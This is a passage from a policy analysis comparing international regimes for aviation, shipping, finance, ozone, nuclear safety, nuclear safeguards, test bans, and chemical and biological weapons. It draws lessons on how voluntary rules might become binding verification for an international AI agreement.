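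### Shipping: amendments that bind unless states object

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also had binding treaties long before it had audits. Each ship flies the flag of a state, which must inspect the ship and enforce the rules. Flag states earn fees from registering ships, and an owner who dislikes a strict flag state can register with another. An AI developer could similarly threaten to leave a country that enforces rules strictly.

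IMO's first difficulty was keeping its treaties up to date. Under the 1960 version of the main safety treaty, the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, so a state that was slow to accept a change could delay it even while supporting it. Governments agreed on six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but too few governments formally accepted them.

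The 1974 version of SOLAS reversed the default for most technical rules, so that amendments take effect unless enough parties object. This procedure is known as tacit acceptance. IMO's safety committee, which any party to the treaty may join for this purpose, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority. The parties then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that did not object.

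If a treaty had 160 parties, 54 would have to object to block an amendment by number of objections. A much smaller group could come close to blocking it by tonnage, since Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register well over a third of the world fleet. The tonnage test reassures states that have the most ships to bring into compliance. An AI treaty could also weight objections by compute, but so few countries hold most of the world's compute that one or two of them would gain a veto.

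Tacit acceptance made it easier to write rules, but it did not show whether flag states enforced them. A group of members proposed audits in 2002. IMO's Assembly adopted a voluntary scheme in 2005, and the first audits took place the following year. In 2009 the Assembly set a timetable for making the scheme compulsory. In 2013 it adopted a code that defined what auditors would check, and members then wrote the audits into the main treaties. They adopted the SOLAS amendment in May 2014, had until 1 July 2015 to object, and had to comply from 1 January 2016.

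The voluntary scheme therefore lasted about ten years, and for the last six governments knew roughly when it would end. They had time to hire staff and fix their laws, and little reason to treat the voluntary stage as permanent. The scheme is an example of agreeing in advance when a voluntary rule will become binding, although IMO needed the tacit acceptance procedure to keep to its timetable.

Auditors now visit each member about every seven years and examine how it performs as a flag, port and coastal state. The state then responds with a plan to correct the problems they found. IMO's audits have a firmer legal basis than ICAO's, but they create less public pressure because IMO shares the general lessons in summaries that do not name the states.

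Much of that pressure comes from ports instead. The tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany in 1978, and in 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships under a common system, the Paris Memorandum. They can detain unsafe ships, and they rank flags by past performance and inspect ships with badly rated flags more often. European ports were enforcing IMO's rules on foreign ships more than thirty years before IMO's own audits became compulsory.

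### Finance: recommendations that banks enforce

In 1989 the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issued forty recommendations on money laundering in 1990. The FATF's mandate expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. In her chapter for Microsoft's collection, the political scientist Julia Morse counts 39 members and a large network of associated countries. She notes that the recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation.

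In a FATF peer review, a team of officials from several countries reads a country's laws, visits the country to question regulators and banks, and drafts a report, which the full membership discusses and approves. Since 2013 assessors have graded a country's laws separately from how well they work in practice, which makes it harder to pass by having good laws alone. The AI equivalent would be to check whether a regulator has the power to delay a release and whether it has ever done so.

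FATF became much tougher in 2000. Early that year its members threatened to suspend Austria unless it abolished anonymous savings accounts, and Austria complied. In June they published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. They added eight more in 2001, and by October 2006 all 23 had done enough to be removed. The present system dates from about 2010 and has two public lists. Countries on the milder list have promised to fix their shortcomings under closer monitoring. FATF calls on all governments to require extra checks on business with countries on the stricter list, or to take countermeasures against them.

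The lists work mainly through banks. FATF's members write its recommendations into their own laws, which require banks to check customers and payments from a country more closely when FATF calls for it. Some banks decide that the business is not worth the extra work and the risk of a fine from their own regulator. FATF does not call for extra checks on countries on the milder list, but cautious banks may treat them as riskier anyway, and researchers have tried to measure the resulting harm to those countries.

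Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council obliged every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and in 2005 it strongly urged all states to implement FATF's recommendations. Morse points out that such resolutions lend legal weight to soft law. States that had no part in writing the recommendations thus came under pressure from the Security Council as well as from the banks.

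Many countries on the first list objected that they had been judged by rules they had not helped to write. The International Monetary Fund also disliked the approach, and in 2002 FATF stopped adding countries to that list while the two worked on joint assessments. FATF also has less influence over large members. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade on the rule about identifying the real owners of companies, but its other results were good enough to keep it off the lists. An AI body on this model might discipline small countries that host data centres but have little effect on the two or three countries that matter most.

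It would also need private firms to do what the banks do. Cloud providers, chip suppliers and insurers are candidates, because developers in many countries depend on them. But banks act on the lists partly because their own governments fine them for careless business, and no government has backed an AI list with similar fines.

### Ozone: a quick protocol with trade bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which was binding but committed them mainly to research, exchange of information and unspecified "appropriate measures". It did not require them to cut CFCs by any particular amount, so any such cuts remained voluntary.

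Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Industry's position was also changing. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and American producers feared further rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. On 16 September 1987, thirty months after the convention, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998.

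Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to binding cuts that they could change quickly, before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The theory that uncertainty favours soft law implies that they should have waited or settled for a guideline. The protocol requires experts to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and the parties can adjust the cuts in response.

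An adjustment changes the size or date of a cut for a chemical that the protocol already covers. The parties first try to reach consensus, but if they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that the majority includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. (The original version required the majority to represent half of world consumption instead.) The decision binds every party six months after formal notice, with no ratification and no right to opt out, so it is stronger than tacit acceptance. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, so each government can still refuse controls on new chemicals.

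The parties to the Montreal Protocol used its adjustment procedure almost immediately. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. If AI negotiators copied this clause for a compute threshold, states would have to accept in advance that a majority might set a threshold they disliked, which is a lot to ask of a country that leads in AI.

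The Montreal Protocol's trade measures gave states a reason to join. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol from 1990, and exports to those countries from 1993. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it complied fully with the cuts. The protocol also could not enter into force until at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the founders did not risk restricting themselves while most of the market stayed out.

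Penalties were not enough to bring poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol. The protocol gave them ten more years to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay their extra costs. China and India joined soon afterwards. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, and its checks are light by the standards of arms control. Parties report their production and trade every year, and a committee of ten examines cases of non-compliance, usually offering help before it recommends harsher measures. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although official reports showed almost no production. They later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where the government acted against illegal producers, and emissions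 fell again. The protocol could rely on self-reporting partly because scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, whereas an illicit AI training run leaves no trace that distant monitoring stations can detect.

### Nuclear safety: the amendment that failed

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl persuaded governments that a badly run reactor could harm people far beyond national borders. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, it is binding but imprecise. According to its preamble, it commits states to safety principles rather than "detailed safety standards". A state with an unsafe older reactor must urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If the state cannot bring the reactor up to standard, it must plan to close it, but it may consider its energy needs and the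 economic effects when choosing the date.

Peer review is the only check on compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each government writes a report on its own plants, the others read it and send questions, and they discuss it confidentially at a meeting held about every three years. Teams from the IAEA have inspected safety at individual plants since the 1980s, but only where a government invites them, and the convention gives nobody a right of entry.

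On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment under which states would have to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land for years. The same aim would have guided improvements at existing plants, which was the expensive part because countries with many old reactors might have had to rebuild sections of them.

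The parties sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The United States and Russia, both with large fleets of older reactors, opposed the amendment. American officials also argued that ratification would take years and leave states with different duties. The conference could not reach consensus and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration keeps most of the Swiss aim for new plants and calls for timely improvements to old ones where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable". It is not legally binding, but the parties agreed to report on it in later peer reviews.

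The American argument about ratification had some force. An amendment needs consensus or, failing that, the votes of two-thirds of all parties. Three-quarters of the parties must then ratify it, and it binds only those that do. With 80 parties, that would be 54 votes and 60 ratifications. States could have used the delay to avoid the new duty without openly rejecting it, as they had with the shipping amendments of the 1960s. Tacit acceptance would have removed the delay, but the states with the most to lose could still have opted out.

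In July 2014 the EU's members did what the wider group could not and adopted a binding directive with a similar safety objective. The objective is mandatory for new plants and a reference for improving old ones. The directive also requires peer reviews of particular technical subjects at least every six years. EU members already had a common legislature of sorts and a court to enforce the directive. This fits the argument for starting with a club, except that the countries outside had no particular reason to join.

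Nearly every country with nuclear power takes part in the convention's reviews, and regulators may learn from questions they would not otherwise face. Without the convention, some countries would probably report nothing. But after one of the worst nuclear accidents in history, when public attention was at its height, nearly four years of effort added no binding duties to it.

### Why four regimes became stricter

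The table compares the five histories. Times in the final column run from the start of the voluntary or framework stage, except for nuclear safety, where they run from the accident.

| | How it began | Pressure to change | Legal step | Checking now | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Binding standards from 1944; voluntary assessments by 1996 | US assessments; poor results in ICAO's own | Assembly resolution and identical memoranda | Continuous monitoring and audits | About 3 years |
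| Shipping | Binding treaties; voluntary audits from 2006 | Doubts about flag states | Treaty amendments by tacit acceptance | Audit about every 7 years, plus port inspections | About 10 years |
| Finance | Non-binding recommendations in 1990 | Lax financial centres, then terrorism | None for the recommendations themselves; national laws | Peer review and public lists | 10 years to the first list |
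| Ozone | Framework convention in 1985 | Ozone loss; producers' support | Protocol of 1987, then adjustments | Annual reports and atmospheric measurements | 2.5 years |
| Nuclear safety | Convention with peer review in 1994 | Fukushima | Amendment failed; declaration in 2015 | Peer review | No binding change after 4 years |

The four successes all involve something that crosses borders and that other countries can refuse. An airline needs permission to land, a ship needs a port, a bank needs foreign banks to deal with it, and a CFC producer needs export markets. A reactor stays in one place and sells most of its power at home, so foreign governments have little to withhold from a country that runs it badly. An AI company that sells access to a model abroad resembles an airline, because other states could refuse it entry until its regulator met a common standard. The proposal for jurisdictional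 certification of AI is based on ICAO, IMO and FATF for this reason. But, as with a reactor, other states have less to refuse when a company uses a dangerous model only inside its own laboratories, or a government uses one in its armed forces.

In most of the four, states with large markets also acted before everyone agreed. The FAA assessed foreign regulators, European ports detained foreign ships, and the G7 wrote the first rules on money laundering. In Microsoft's collection, Morse similarly finds that success depends on leaders with the expertise to write standards and the market power to enforce them, and that the United States has most often provided this leadership. That is discouraging for AI while Washington opposes a global regulator, although a large market such as the EU could provide some of the leadership.

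Procedures for changing the rules also mattered, and states had usually agreed on them before they knew how they would use them. IMO made its audits compulsory through a clause from 1974, and ozone negotiators wrote the adjustment procedure before they knew how deep the cuts would have to be. The parties to the nuclear convention, by contrast, had to use a slow procedure when they already knew who would pay. An AI body that starts with voluntary standards could still write an adjustment clause into its founding document, while governments find it harder to predict whom the clause will hurt.

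The cases are weaker evidence for rules that require real sacrifice. Airlines and their governments already want aircraft to land safely, so the audits mostly push states towards something they accept in principle. Ozone is the only one of the four cases in which states quickly gave up a valuable product, and its protocol combined the first cuts with trade bans, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. If an AI agreement required developers to stop training their most capable models, the record of aviation audits would be a poor guide to whether they would obey.

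Writers also tend to choose cases that succeeded. Microsoft began with organisations that people were already mentioning in debates about AI, and these are mostly ones that survived and became important. Voluntary schemes that faded away are rarely studied. At the Earth Summit in 1992, for example, governments adopted an expressly non-binding statement of principles on forests, and more than thirty years later there is still no global forest treaty. The climate convention of the same year followed the ozone sequence of a framework first and a protocol later, but the United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and Canada withdrew from it. Nobody has a full list of regimes that began with voluntary or weak rules, so five histories cannot show what share of them became stricter.

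Some of the successes may also be hard to repeat. *International AI Institutions* warns that comparisons with organisations set up decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed. By Morse's figures, the number of treaty-based organisations rose from 66 in 1945 to 313 by the end of the Cold War, but most of the growth since then has been in informal bodies, which now number nearly 150. ICAO and IMO originated in the 1940s, when states readily created treaty bodies. FATF was set up at the end of the Cold War and needed no treaty, which makes it a more realistic model for a new AI body, provided that the G7 or a similar group is willing to start one.

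## Case histories from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons require governments to give up something they badly want, which aviation audits and shipping rules seldom do. States have built four such regimes, taking the steps in quite different orders. They began nuclear safeguards with narrow rules and widened them over forty years. For the nuclear test ban, scientists designed and tested a monitoring network before there was a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention had compulsory inspections from its first day, after years of rehearsal. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, and the effort to add them collapsed in 2001. Technical work came before the main attempts at binding inspection, including the one that failed, so we can learn little from its timing alone about whether it helped.

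### Nuclear safeguards, one reactor at a time

The Baruch Plan, proposed by the United States in 1946, was the first and most ambitious plan for controlling nuclear energy. It would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports two explanations for its failure, both of which may be right. One is Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. The other is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

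The IAEA began eleven years later with far less power. Under its Statute, which took effect in 1957, it must spread peaceful nuclear energy and ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. A state that wanted uranium, equipment or other help from the IAEA had to promise not to use it for military ends and to accept safeguards on that project. States that did not ask for help had no such obligations, though they could volunteer their own facilities for safeguards.

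Within such a project, the Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material, and to anyone whose job involves it. If they find a breach, the Board of Governors, the group of member states that runs the agency, must report it to the Security Council. The Board can also cut off assistance and ask the state to return what it has received. Few governments in the 1950s could have built a reactor alone, so the agency's help with nuclear technology gave them a reason to join and to comply.

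Promoting civilian nuclear technology was risky when suppliers did not require inspections. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not inspect it.

The IAEA took more than three years to agree on its first safeguards rules. *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat, the nuclear material in them, and small research facilities. A large power reactor today produces about 3,000 megawatts. The rules left out mines, reactors under 3 megawatts, and states with no more than 200 grams of plutonium. A state with up to a kilogram had to send one routine report a year and received no routine inspections. The rules did not bind a state until it signed a specific agreement, and the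 Board was to review the whole system after two years.

Britain complained that the draft was too vague and left too many questions for the Board to settle case by case, according to a declassified IAEA paper. The United States, which already had nuclear weapons and so had little to prove, offered to put four of its reactors under the system, according to an IAEA bulletin. This gave the inspectors somewhere to practise and made the scheme look less like something powerful countries imposed on weaker ones.

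The limits did not last long. In February 1964 the Board extended the rules to larger reactors, according to IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964). It issued a broader system in 1965 and soon added plants that process or manufacture nuclear fuel. The later texts, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allowed more inspections where the danger was greater. They measured material in effective kilograms, which gave more weight to material more useful for a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counted as one, while a kilogram of uranium enriched to 20 per cent counted as 0.04 (0.2 squared). A reactor with no more than one effective kilogram received no routine inspections, one with 20 to 25 could receive five a year, and inspectors could enter one with more than 60 at any time.

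All this still covered single items. A government could have one reactor under safeguards and a second, unsafeguarded one next door.

### Wider coverage, narrower access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed that gap for its members without nuclear weapons by requiring them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA describes this as a shift from safeguarding separate facilities to safeguarding the full fuel cycle. Negotiators wrote the model safeguards agreement, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, in less than a year.

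Ten years of working rules surely helped them write it so fast, and those early rules shaped the inspections. But experience with small reactors did not create the obligation to accept inspections. American and Soviet interest probably explains why so many states had to accept them. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

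Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, worried that inspectors would disrupt their plants and pass secrets to competitors. So the new agreement covered far more material than the Statute's project safeguards but gave inspectors less freedom to move around. It relied mainly on material accounting, which resembles the stocktaking of a warehouse. The operator divides a plant into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and periodically counts what is there. Two sums follow:

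book inventory = last physical count + additions − removals

material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical count

Suppose an area starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. The books show 320 kg, but the measured stock is 318.8 kg, so 1.2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the instruments may be slightly wrong. If the measurements have a standard error of 1 kg, measurement error alone would produce a discrepancy at least that large, in either direction, in about 23 per cent of counts.

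The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a 1 kg error is tolerable. But a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with 1 per cent uncertainty has an error of 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Because accounting alone cannot show that no plutonium has been diverted from such a plant, inspectors also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between counts, and they must state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

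Under the agreement, inspectors on routine visits can enter only "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance, and they can read the accounting and operating records. They give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, although they may make some visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff.

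Even the number of inspection days has a limit. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days a year. For a plutonium plant with E effective kilograms, the annual maximum is 450 person-days or 30 × √E, whichever is larger. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 person-days, and one with four times as much material only twice as many. A state may also remove material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, and the agency has no right to classified information about that use.

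If the agency thinks it has too little information, it can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the agreed points. But it must first consult the state and get its agreement. Disagreements go to the Board and sometimes to arbitrators, and the Board can demand urgent action. These steps give a government with something to hide several chances to delay.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

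Iraq had a comprehensive agreement of this kind. Inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found no diversion. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to accept far more intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq's accounts, though broadly correct, had left out a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits.

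North Korea then exposed the weakness of special inspections. Samples taken in 1992 suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, but the inspectors still did not get in.

The IAEA says these two cases showed that it had to look for undeclared material and activities as well as count what states declared. Between 1993 and 1995 it worked out which measures it could take under existing agreements and which needed new legal authority. During those years, several countries also let it test environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and laboratories search the dust for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium that reveal past work. The IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional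 Protocol in May 1997.

Under the protocol, states report much more, including uranium mines, some fuel research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and take samples. Outside such sites their rights are more limited, and the state can cover sensitive areas or restrict access to them. The sampling trials made these rights easier to write and defend, but governments were persuaded that they needed them only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and agreement took another six years.

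Each state has to accept the protocol separately. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had the protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement without the protocol at the end of 2024, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. States with nuclear weapons choose which of the protocol's measures to accept.

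The IAEA can conclude less about a state that has not joined the additional protocol. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) covers the 134 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force at the end of 2022. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of them. It was still checking the other 60 for undeclared material, and could conclude only that their declared material was in peaceful use. Twenty-five years after the IAEA's Board approved the protocol, the agency could give its full assurance for fewer than half of the world's states.

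Lenient early terms have also been hard to remove. In 2024 the IAEA could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 15 of 190 states. All 15 still used the original version of an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material, which suspends most reporting and inspection. The agency had replaced that version in 2005, but each state had to agree to the change.

The system is nevertheless large, and in 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It is also vulnerable to war. Five months after military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but had not resumed full inspections, according to a statement by the IAEA's director general (IAEA, 2025).

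Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses this gradual history as a model for an "IAEA for AI". The gradual approach worked in that almost every state now has some safeguards. But the Additional Protocol came forty years after the Statute, and the largest steps followed a treaty that both superpowers wanted and a secret programme that inspectors had missed.

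### Seismologists before diplomats

Scientists had a larger part in the nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect most explosions above 5 kilotons (a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb). New American data soon suggested that small underground tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and governments began to argue over how many suspicious events a year they could inspect on the ground. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. They could not agree on a number, so the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

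In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic records to help verify a future ban on nuclear tests. Members did not have to agree that there should be a ban. An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. A single station often cannot distinguish them or locate the source, but many stations with compatible instruments and a common way of reporting do much better.

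The group tested its ideas in progressively larger trials. Thirty-seven countries took part in the first, in 1984, in which stations mostly sent brief summaries, such as when a wave arrived and how large it was. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged complete digital records, which let analysts elsewhere check the work. The third began in 1995, used a prototype data centre near Washington, and ran while diplomats were writing the treaty.

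The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower dispute. In 1974 the superpowers had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The suspicion arose partly because seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than beneath the American one in Nevada. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore registered about 0.35 higher in magnitude than the same explosion in Nevada. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 when the yield increases tenfold, so anyone who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield almost threefold (10^(0.35/0.75)) and could mistake a legal 150-kiloton explosion for one of more than 400 kilotons.

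In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both teams used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. This estimate hardly depends on distant geology, and scientists could then compare it with seismic readings of the same explosion.

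Two years later the countries signed a protocol that allowed such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection above 35, and the 1974 treaty entered into force. In this case the technical work came close to causing the agreement, because the Americans had a specific objection about verification and the experiment resolved it. But Gorbachev had also made Soviet policy much more open, and the Soviet Union was very unlikely to have let American scientists lay cables at its test site in 1980.

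The full ban owes more to politics. The Cold War ended, and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In 1995 the nuclear powers needed other states to agree to extend the NPT indefinitely, and they promised a test ban by 1996 as part of the bargain. The seismologists' work had gone on for almost twenty years without leading to negotiations. But once governments wanted to negotiate, they could adopt much of a network that scientists had already tried out, and they finished in under three years. Without that work, the chance might have passed before negotiators agreed on how to verify a ban.

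The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries. The United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, has signed but not ratified it, as have China, Egypt, Iran and Israel. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The ratification requirement would be a bad one for an AI treaty to copy, because it gives each of the 44 countries a veto.

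The monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. Signatories pay for a preparatory commission in Vienna, which has built most of the planned 321 stations. The stations detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. It also supplies data for tsunami warnings, which gives governments a reason to keep paying. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, so the voluntary arrangement covers only the monitoring that states find easiest to accept.

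### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

States banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but not their possession. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty that allowed inspections almost anywhere at short notice, and many observers thought it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory challenge inspections in 1987, and American officials then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at secret American sites.

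From 1988, many governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants to find out which records inspectors needed, how long a visit took and how to protect trade secrets. Britain also ran practice challenge inspections at military sites. These exercises helped develop managed access, under which the host can cover equipment, lock away papers, switch off screens and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random from a large building. If the host keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing illegal is there.

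The chemical industry also took part. Companies met officials from 66 governments in Canberra in 1989, after reports that Western firms had supplied the Iraqi and Libyan weapons programmes damaged the industry's reputation. Industry representatives advised on which chemicals to list and what quantities should trigger reporting. They had commercial reasons to help, because they expected a treaty of some kind and preferred rules that a working factory could follow.

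The rehearsals probably contributed more to this treaty than the early safeguards rules did to the NPT. Managed access resolved a dispute that could have blocked the treaty, or at least removed challenge inspections from it. But the larger political decisions had other causes. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and Western troops had faced the same threat in the Gulf War. In May 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small stockpile until every capable state had joined.

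The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It was binding from the start, but negotiating it took more than a decade. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they do. By July 2023 they had destroyed the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared, most of it Russian and American.

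The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, broadly by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on the third and least restricted list must report it, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes may receive routine inspections. Members also restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries outside the convention. American companies warned senators that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

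Challenge inspection is the most intrusive part. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it finds frivolous or abusive, but three-quarters of its members must vote to do so. By contrast, in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA has to negotiate for access beyond the agreed points.

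| | Where inspectors may go | Notice | How a state can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | Agreed strategic points and records | 24 hours or a week; some visits unannounced | Reject individual inspectors |
| IAEA special inspection | Further locations or information | After consultation | Withhold agreement, which sends the dispute to the Board |
| Additional Protocol visit | Anywhere on a nuclear site; some places outside | 24 hours, or 2 if already on site | Manage access to protect secrets |
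| OPCW challenge inspection | Any place in a member's territory | 12 hours before arrival in the country | Manage access; up to 108 hours from arrival before entry to the site |

No challenge inspection is known to have taken place since the convention took effect. Deterrence may be part of the reason, since an inspection, like the penalties Downs described, never has to be used if it deters. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Syria continued to use chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and its declaration was incomplete. Members relied instead on special OPCW missions, first to establish whether attacks had taken place and, after a vote in 2018, to identify who was responsible.

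Governments may fear that the accused state will retaliate with a request of its own, or that inspectors will find nothing and embarrass the accuser. A precise request can also reveal an intelligence source. And the longer members leave the right to request an inspection unused, the more hostile the first request will seem. An AI treaty with challenge inspections could have the same problem. It might be better to let the inspectorate choose some short-notice visits itself, partly at random, so that a visit does not amount to an accusation.

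### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Britain and the United States accepted the lack of inspectors partly because they had already given up biological weapons and thought them of little military use, so the treaty required little of them by the standards of Downs and colleagues.

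The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, was also its largest violator. It secretly expanded its programme soon after signing and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. For two decades the binding ban did not visibly restrain the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

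In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual reports on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and related research. In 1991 they added past weapons programmes and vaccine plants to the reports. All members are politically expected to report, but there is no penalty for failing to. In the late 1980s roughly 20 to 40 of the more than 100 members reported each year. About 70 of 163 did so in 2010, and about 100 of just over 180, a little over half, did so in the early 2020s.

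Nobody checks the reports either. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the beginning but left out its weapons programme. The exchange may still help honest governments understand one another's laboratories, but it offers little protection against the most worrying case, a government that hides a weapons programme.

Members tried to add verification. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to study it from a scientific and technical standpoint only, which was the most the United States would accept. The group examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images to inspections, and concluded in 1993 that some combinations could be useful. The report led to negotiations, which began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft protocol of about 210 pages that provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches.

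In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any further work on it. American officials argued that it would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats. They also feared that it would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment, which several developing countries wanted to loosen. Members could act only by consensus, so the negotiations ended. Other governments, including Russia, China and Iran, also had serious objections, but after the American refusal they did not have to say whether they would have signed.

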